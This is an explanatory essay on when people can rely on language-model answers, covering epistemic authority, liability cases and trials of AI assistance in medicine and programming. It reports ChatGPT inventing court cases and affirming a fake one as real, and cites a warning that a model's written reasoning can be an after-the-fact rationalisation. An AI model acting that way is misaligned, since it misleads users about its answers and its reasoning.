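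Listeners can also trace a claim to its origin by asking questions. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol has called her a liar and Bob has called her a cheat. If David asks Carol and Bob how they know, he may learn that both heard it from Eve, so he has one witness instead of two. A model's unsourced summary can look like a consensus when it rests on a single claim that many websites have copied, and the reader has nobody to ask where the claim came from.

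TsviBT mainly concludes that people should not publish a model's text as if they had written it. This would hold even if models turned out to have minds, because the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it. The rule is good for anyone passing on an answer, but the tenant already knows that she is reading a model's text and wants to know whether she can learn anything from it.

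One of TsviBT's readers compared two imaginary posts: a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which anyone can easily verify, and a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had generated both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. The tenant's deadline is more like the number, because the statute sets the same date no matter who cites it. A claim that local landlords usually give in after one letter is more like the accounts, because its value depends on someone having seen it happen.

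### The developer's reputation and the model's replies

When a language model gives wrong answers, its developer's reputation can suffer, rather than the model's. Copilot's published error rates embarrassed Microsoft before the midterms, and the risk of such embarrassment gives a company a reason to improve the answers that outsiders test.

The developer has much less reason than a lawyer to worry about the tenant's answer. A lawyer with 200 clients will notice an angry one, while a company with hundreds of millions of users may never learn that its model gave her the wrong date. No employee saw the answer before she did, so nobody decided it was good enough to risk the company's reputation. That reputation is therefore some evidence of how well the model performs on average, but weak evidence that it is right about an obscure rule nobody has tested it on.

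TsviBT also holds that a model's text is not open to inquiry. In one sense it is, since the tenant can ask follow-up questions all evening, and few lawyers would give that much time for $200. Another of TsviBT's readers pointed out that models can describe the code they ran and the mistakes they corrected. But a good reply may not explain how the model reached its first answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an output that was already settled.

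Questioning a model can even mislead the person who asks, as it did many of the students who discussed their answers with one in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The tenant will gain more from asking for the section of the statute than from asking the model to defend its answer.

A lawyer who realises a week after the meeting that the date was wrong can still phone the tenant before she misses the deadline, and has good reason to do so. A chatbot does not normally return to a finished conversation to correct a mistake, even if the next version of the model would give the right date.

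### Relying on an instrument

People act on a thermometer's readings if it has been accurate, without asking about its reputation, and one could argue that they should treat a reliable model the same way. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reply in *The Testimony Gap* that people who seem to rely on a machine are usually relying on other people who have vouched for it, such as its manufacturer or a regulator.

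Sparrow and Flenady start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is an act the speaker is responsible for. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, so hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. It follows that machines cannot assert claims, and they conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it.

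Another of Brandom's examples shows that a report can be good evidence even if the speaker can't vouch for it. Suppose a parrot is trained to squawk "That is red!" and does so for 95% of red objects and 5% of others. Someone who was 50% confident that a hidden object was red should be 95% confident after hearing the squawk, although the parrot understands nothing and nobody could blame it for a mistake. Brandom accepts such inferences because the squawk is a reliable sign of the colour.

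Sparrow and Flenady accept them too, but say the person who observed the parrot is responsible for the conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, "the parrot said so" may excuse that person but does not justify the claim. They also allow that someone with a record of sound judgment may vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably, even without knowing how it works. The office manager could therefore vouch for a model's spreadsheet formulas if she had thoroughly tested 130 of them.

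On this reading, their argument does not show that an answer nobody vouches for is worthless as evidence. The squawk is just as well correlated with the colour before anyone has counted how often the two match, but until someone has, a listener can't know how much weight to give it. The same is true of a model's answers if nobody has tested it on the relevant kind of question.

Models need more of this testing than thermometers do, because evidence about one kind of question may not carry over to another. A thermometer that is accurate at 10, 20 and 30 degrees is almost certainly accurate at 25, but a model can do very well on medical examinations and still give voters the wrong deadline.

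Miller (2023) argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that if models can make real contributions to science, they can also be held responsible for their errors, and so meet the criteria for authorship. Even if that is right, a model cannot make amends or pay a penalty, as the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out, so the tenant would still need a person or a company to recover her deposit from.

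### Whether a model can be an authority

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than that person to know about a subject and can help them learn about it. Many people treat their doctors as epistemic authorities. Philosophers usually hold that an authority has to know or understand more than the person who consults it. That seems to exclude language models if, as many philosophers think, these models have no beliefs.

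Rico Hauswald challenged the usual view in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald noticed that people depend on models much as novices depend on experts. One can then deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald chose the third option. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, which is appropriate if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

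Mizrahi gives two arguments against this. The first is that models are "bullshit machines" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, because they produce text without regard for its truth, so their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. The second is that an authority must be accountable for what it says, and a model cannot be.

Hauswald's reply, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, appeared in early 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. The question is a good one, because a source can be reliable without caring whether it is right, as a thermometer is. Reliability and caring usually go together in people, since someone who doesn't care whether a claim is true will often get it wrong, but testing can establish a model's error rate directly. Mizrahi's second argument is harder to answer with an error rate, though it is more about what happens after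 a mistake than how likely one is.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They conclude that such systems can have at most a weak form of authority, and only in some contexts. In an earlier version (2023), they suggested that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of their own thinking could form a "hybrid" expert with it. A radiologist who knows when to distrust an image classifier might be an example.

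Understanding is useful because it helps an expert handle unusual cases. A lawyer who understands why a deadline exists may realise that it does not apply to a tenant who never received the landlord's letter. But if a model got enough unusual cases right in tests, a user could rely on it for such cases without deciding whether it understood them.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a model as a random walk through possible words and argues that nothing in the procedure separates true continuations from false ones. The same procedure does produce both, but Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's probabilities still carry some information about which of its answers are right.

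### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Even if a model qualifies as an authority, its users have to decide what to do with their own opinions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies. Under the first, called preemptionism, users set aside their own reasons and adopt the authority's view. Under the second, they add that view to the reasons they already have.

Supporters of the first policy argue that mixing one's own judgment with that of a more reliable source makes the result worse. Suppose the tenant has to choose between two deadlines. Her guesses on such questions are right 70% of the time, a model's answers are right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She and the model will disagree on 32% of questions. If she overrules it in a fifth of those disagreements, she will be right 90% of the time, compared with 95% if she always follows it.

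That is a good reason not to overrule the model on a whim, but her own opinion is still useful. The model has a 97.8% chance of being right when she agrees with it and an 89.1% chance when she disagrees. The model's answer is the better choice in both cases, but the answers she disagrees with are more than four times as likely to be wrong, so she can spend her half hour with the statute checking those.

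Lange prefers the second policy, partly because users may assume that an impressive system has already considered whatever they know. The resulting rule is to defer to a suitable authority except in four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which the system has been shown to work;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a human expert or another system of similar reliability disagrees;
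- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth exception will matter most to many users. If the tenant forgot to mention that her landlord gave her a written extension, the model's answer may be wrong for her even if it is right for most tenants. She can tell the model about the extension and ask again. If she counts every hunch as a new reason, though, she will go back to overruling a better source at random.

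Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy in a particular area, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. The closest examples are narrow tools such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot answering a tenant's legal question meets these conditions only if someone has tested it on tenancy law, and the tenant usually hasn't been told whether anyone has.

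### What trust adds to reliance

Many philosophers reserve the word "trust" for relationships in which betrayal is possible. On this view, people rely on a thermometer rather than trust it, because they don't feel betrayed when it breaks. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a widely accepted view that scientists who cannot check one another's work need to trust their colleagues, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. The physicists on Hardwig's 99-author paper could hold a colleague accountable for a bad number, but not a model. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen in a longer exchange, Peters (2024) is less worried and argues that epistemic trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency about the AI.

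In the earlier comparison of a model that is wrong 10% of the time with a $200 lawyer who is wrong 3% of the time, the lawyer was worth the fee only for deposits above about $2,830. If the tenant recovers half her loss on average when the lawyer is wrong, the fee is worth paying for somewhat smaller deposits too.

| Deposit | Model | Lawyer, nothing recovered | Lawyer, half recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
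| $1,500 | $152 | $245 | $222.50 |
| $2,500 | $252 | $275 | $237.50 |
| $5,000 | $502 | $350 | $275 |

The lawyer is now the better choice for deposits above about $2,330. Accountability is therefore worth something to her even if it does not make the lawyer more accurate, but for a small deposit she can still do better with a source that will never compensate her. Comparing error rates and losses in this way is enough for someone who only needs to rely on an answer, but someone who wants the source to own up to a mistake and put it right needs a person or an institution.

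### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, and it refused to refund the difference in fare.

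Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

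The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model, because the conversation predated ChatGPT. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology. Air Canada chose to have a chatbot answer customers' questions about its own fares, and it knew the right answer. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about that company's rules therefore has a better claim than the tenant, who asked a chatbot run by a company unconnected to her landlord.

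The terms of use could also limit the tenant's claim. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warned users in their terms against relying on unchecked answers or treating them as professional advice. For consumers in the United States, OpenAI generally limited its liability to $100 or the user's subscription fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was more. Anthropic's limit was the same, except that it counted six months' fees. Google's general terms set the limit at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever was more. If the tenant paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's or Google's terms and $120 under Anthropic's, even if a wrong answer had lost her a $5,000 deposit. Courts do not always enforce such limits, and consumers in some countries have stronger rights, but she would be unwise to count on compensation.

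### Lawyers who file invented citations

When a professional passes on a model's mistake, courts have held the professional responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and the judge asked for copies, the two submitted text that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not inherently improper, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking its work and for standing by the decisions after others questioned them.

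If looking up a case takes two minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking all six cases would have cost $60. Avoiding the fine would alone justify that cost if the chance of being fined was more than 1.2%, without counting the harm to the client or the lawyers' reputations.

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered the case of a solicitor who had filed documents containing 45 citations in a claim against Qatar National Bank. Eighteen of the citations were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and accepted the blame. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues similarly that researchers who outsource work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes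 in the final product.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By autumn 2025 it already contained several hundred decisions. They show that the threat of a penalty has not been enough to make every lawyer spend a few minutes checking each citation. We don't know how often lawyers do check, because nobody has counted the filings in which they used a model and caught its mistakes.

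Invented cases are also unusually likely to be exposed in court, because the other side has every reason to look them up and the error is indisputable once found. A client who receives the same invented case in a private letter has no opponent to check it. The threat of penalties therefore gives the tenant more reason to trust a lawyer's court filings than the lawyer's private advice.

### Proposals to make models answerable

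Marchal and colleagues propose substitutes for the institutions that stand behind human experts. They want AI systems to demonstrate competence in an area before companies deploy them widely there, and to keep their knowledge up to date. They also want systems to be able to supply an audit trail of the evidence and tools behind a conclusion, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. Users can already ask a model for those conditions.

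Other proposals concern the systems around a model. Each AI agent would carry a secure digital credential that could record its developer, its version and the main data used to train it. Users could then tell when a company had replaced the model and its old track record no longer applied. Agents would also log their exchanges with one another, and a third agent could settle disputes between two others. However, the third agent might make the same mistakes as the other two, because leading models often make the same mistakes.

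Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that credentials would mainly show who produced an answer and would not guarantee that the source was trustworthy. They therefore also want the public to help decide how many errors are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and call for ways to correct mistakes, including public records of major model updates and retractions of outputs shown to be false.

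A public retraction would help the tenant only if she saw it in time. To warn users directly, as a conscientious lawyer warns clients, a company would have to search old conversations for everyone who received the wrong deadline. Many users would prefer that the company not keep those conversations.

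## Whether fallible assistants help the people who use them

An assistant may leave people better off even if it makes mistakes and its maker will not compensate them for those mistakes. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to use the assistant, leaving the rest with what they would normally use, and comparing the results. The comparison includes the effects of missed errors, time spent checking answers, and misunderstandings, so researchers do not have to estimate each one separately.

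The result depends heavily on what the people without the model use instead. If the tenant would never pay $200 for a lawyer, she gains from a model that beats a web search, even if a lawyer would beat both. Many people with a medical question similarly choose between asking a model, searching the web, and waiting to see whether the problem gets worse.

### Members of the public with medical questions

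*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a medical scenario and imagined it was happening to them. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

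Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

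Knowing what to do matters more to a patient than knowing the name of her illness. The models did less well at this, choosing the best action 56.3% of the time on their own, compared with 20% for guessing. People using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who worked on the trial, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial's results support her warning, but they give no reason to think that people choose better actions after a web search. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented and hard for laypeople to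 evaluate, and notes that search results can highlight severe or unlikely conditions.

### How the right answers got lost

Gaps in the models' knowledge cannot explain most of the failures, because the models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition to its user.

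| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation | User listed one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first column to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. More than half of the loss therefore came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

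The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user began by giving only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask about what a patient has not mentioned, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

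The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a user in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users were hardly able to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

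A patient might avoid some of the first loss by describing every symptom, including when it began and how fast it developed, and asking what else the model needs to know. The second loss is harder to avoid, though she could ask which symptoms would distinguish the possible conditions and which of them would need urgent care.

Developers cannot easily find these problems without real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. Models' scores on examination questions did not predict this either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

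The participants' symptoms were invented and they earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than someone who was ill. They also used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. Newer models may ask better questions, which would address the first loss, but higher test scores are weak evidence that they do.

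### Clinicians with and without a model

A later trial in Kenya measured outcomes for real patients, although it tested trained clinicians instead of the public. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, worked with or without a model's help between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

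Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the model may have helped a little or not at all. Failure was rare, so even 23% lower odds would mean only about five fewer failures per thousand patients. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the model.

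The clinicians knew how to examine a patient and what to tell the model, which removed much of the difficulty the Oxford participants faced. But they treated most patients successfully without the model, so it had few failures to prevent. A model could make more difference to people who have no clinician to see, but the Kenyan trial did not include them.

### Programmers who check the output

People who can check an answer face another risk, because using and checking the model may take longer than doing the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. They could use a search engine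 either way, so the study compared working with AI to how they would normally have worked before these tools existed.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economics specialists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers could have avoided the slowdown if they had noticed it, because using AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it.

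Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

Suppose a task takes 120 minutes without AI and 143 with it, including about 13 minutes reviewing the AI's output and about 6 waiting for it. Without the reviewing and waiting, the task would still take 124 minutes, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. The programmers also spent time on prompts and failed attempts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor, the main tool. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

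The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. Someone who already knows which line to change may be able to write the change faster than they can request and check even a good suggestion. On an unfamiliar task, AI can save the time needed to learn how to begin. One programmer, who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

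### A trial that programmers did not want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial and participants | Average change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
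| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The margins of error for both later estimates include no effect from AI. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

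Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 50% on the other two, or 14% overall. If she withholds those two from the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than its estimates. Some programmers also did other work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. This could have made the estimates too high or too low.

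The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, AI may have slowed the programmers' ordinary work by less than 19%. The participant also found it much harder to believe that the newer models still slowed programmers down.

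A programmer's refusal to work without AI is some evidence that AI helps, but the programmers in the first trial were also confident that it did. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise much more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, someone who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast but gains little if the chart was barely worth an hour.

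Seven people in the survey reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could view the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier measurements had not matched what people believed.

### Later measurements of newer models

The newest measurements mostly compare one model with another, because few people now work without one. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 was better than no AI on this task,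 the speedup from Fable 5 compared with no AI would be larger.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines a period in which programmers lost access to Fable 5 and later regained it. When they had access, projects accepted their proposed changes 1.4 percentage points more often, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase. This is consistent with METR's result, because a programmer may finish a change sooner without making it more likely to be accepted. METR's task also had a clear measure of success, while the people who run a project judge a change partly on its style and fit with the rest of the code.

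METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and METR had no comparison group working without AI. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

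All these figures leave out some of the work that AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. The data come from companies' ordinary work, so they cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. But a firm that measured only how quickly each programmer finished would miss these increases.

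### Novices and experts

Programmers who knew their projects well gained the least in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies had generally found larger gains among less experienced workers. For example, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz (2025) also found that when law students used GPT-4 on exam questions, those near the bottom of the class improved greatly and those near the top did worse.

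*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

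Novices have more to gain because they would more often be wrong without help. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its users always accept its answer. A novice who would have been right 30% of the time gains 60 percentage points, even without being able to check any answers, while an expert who would have been right 95% of the time loses five.

The calculation assumes that the user asks the right question and understands the answer. The medical students probably knew which findings mattered, so they could describe a case even though they were novices at diagnosing it. The Oxford participants lacked both skills, and the model did not help them.

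Fortune (2025) relays the view that experienced lawyers get the most out of Claude because they write better prompts and are better at judging its output. An expert with a model may well produce better work than a novice with one, but the expert's work would have been better even if neither had used it. To find out which group gains more, a trial has to compare each with similar people working unaided.

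### People and models compared with the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if the better of the two averaged 75, the combination would average 72.7.

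The combination still outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, according to the account of the analysis in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The results also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Combinations tended to lose on decisions but did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

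*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated analysis that adds new studies as they appear, reported the same overall pattern in October 2026. People did better with AI than alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The physicians who saw wrong advice fit this pattern too. They were more accurate with the model's help, but still less accurate than the model alone, which scored 87.5%. Fortune describes an advertising trial in which ads made entirely by AI increased clicks by 19%, while ads that people made and AI then edited were less effective.

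A person and a model together can fall short because the person overrules good advice, accepts bad advice or, as in the Oxford trial, doesn't give the model the information it needs. A patient who does worse with the model than the model would do alone still has reason to use it, since otherwise she would have only her own judgment or a web search. In the Oxford trial, people with a model did no better than people without one, which is a worse result than the average in these analyses.

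### Results that would count against an assistant

An assistant can be worth using even if it is worse than a specialist, but some results would show that a person should stop using it. The tenant should stop, for example, if a trial showed that people found the right deadline no more often with a model than with a web search, and saved no time or money. If people were equally accurate with both but took five minutes with the model instead of thirty with the search, the model would still be useful.

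In the Oxford trial, people who used 2024 models to assess their symptoms named fewer relevant conditions than the control group and chose no better actions. For programmers like those in METR's first trial, an assistant helps if it reduces the total time a task takes, including writing prompts and checking and repairing the output. The tools of early 2025 slowed the programmers in that trial, but later results suggest a speedup.

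An assistant can also increase the total harm from mistakes while reducing their number. Suppose that, of 100 people with a medical question, 57 choose the wrong action after a web search and 50 do so after asking a model. Suppose also that one of the 57 and two of the 50 stay at home during an emergency, and that this mistake is as bad as 20 ordinary ones. The total harm is then equivalent to 76 ordinary mistakes for the search and 88 for the model, so the search would be the better choice. A trial therefore has to count serious errors separately and include enough people to detect them.

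An assistant may still be useful even if a trial finds no clear difference. If the office manager values her time at $30 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription needs to save her only 40 minutes a month to pay for itself. That is about 0.4% of a 160-hour working month, too small a share for any of these trials to have detected. METR's estimate for the new programmers is compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 15% saving, and a 15% saving would be worth far more than the subscription price.

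She could run a small trial by tossing a coin before each spreadsheet task to decide whether to use the model. She would record how long each task took, including any time spent later on fixing mistakes, and would include the tasks she would least like to do by hand. Forty tasks could reveal a large effect but not a small one, since even METR's 246 tasks left a margin of error from 2% to 39%.
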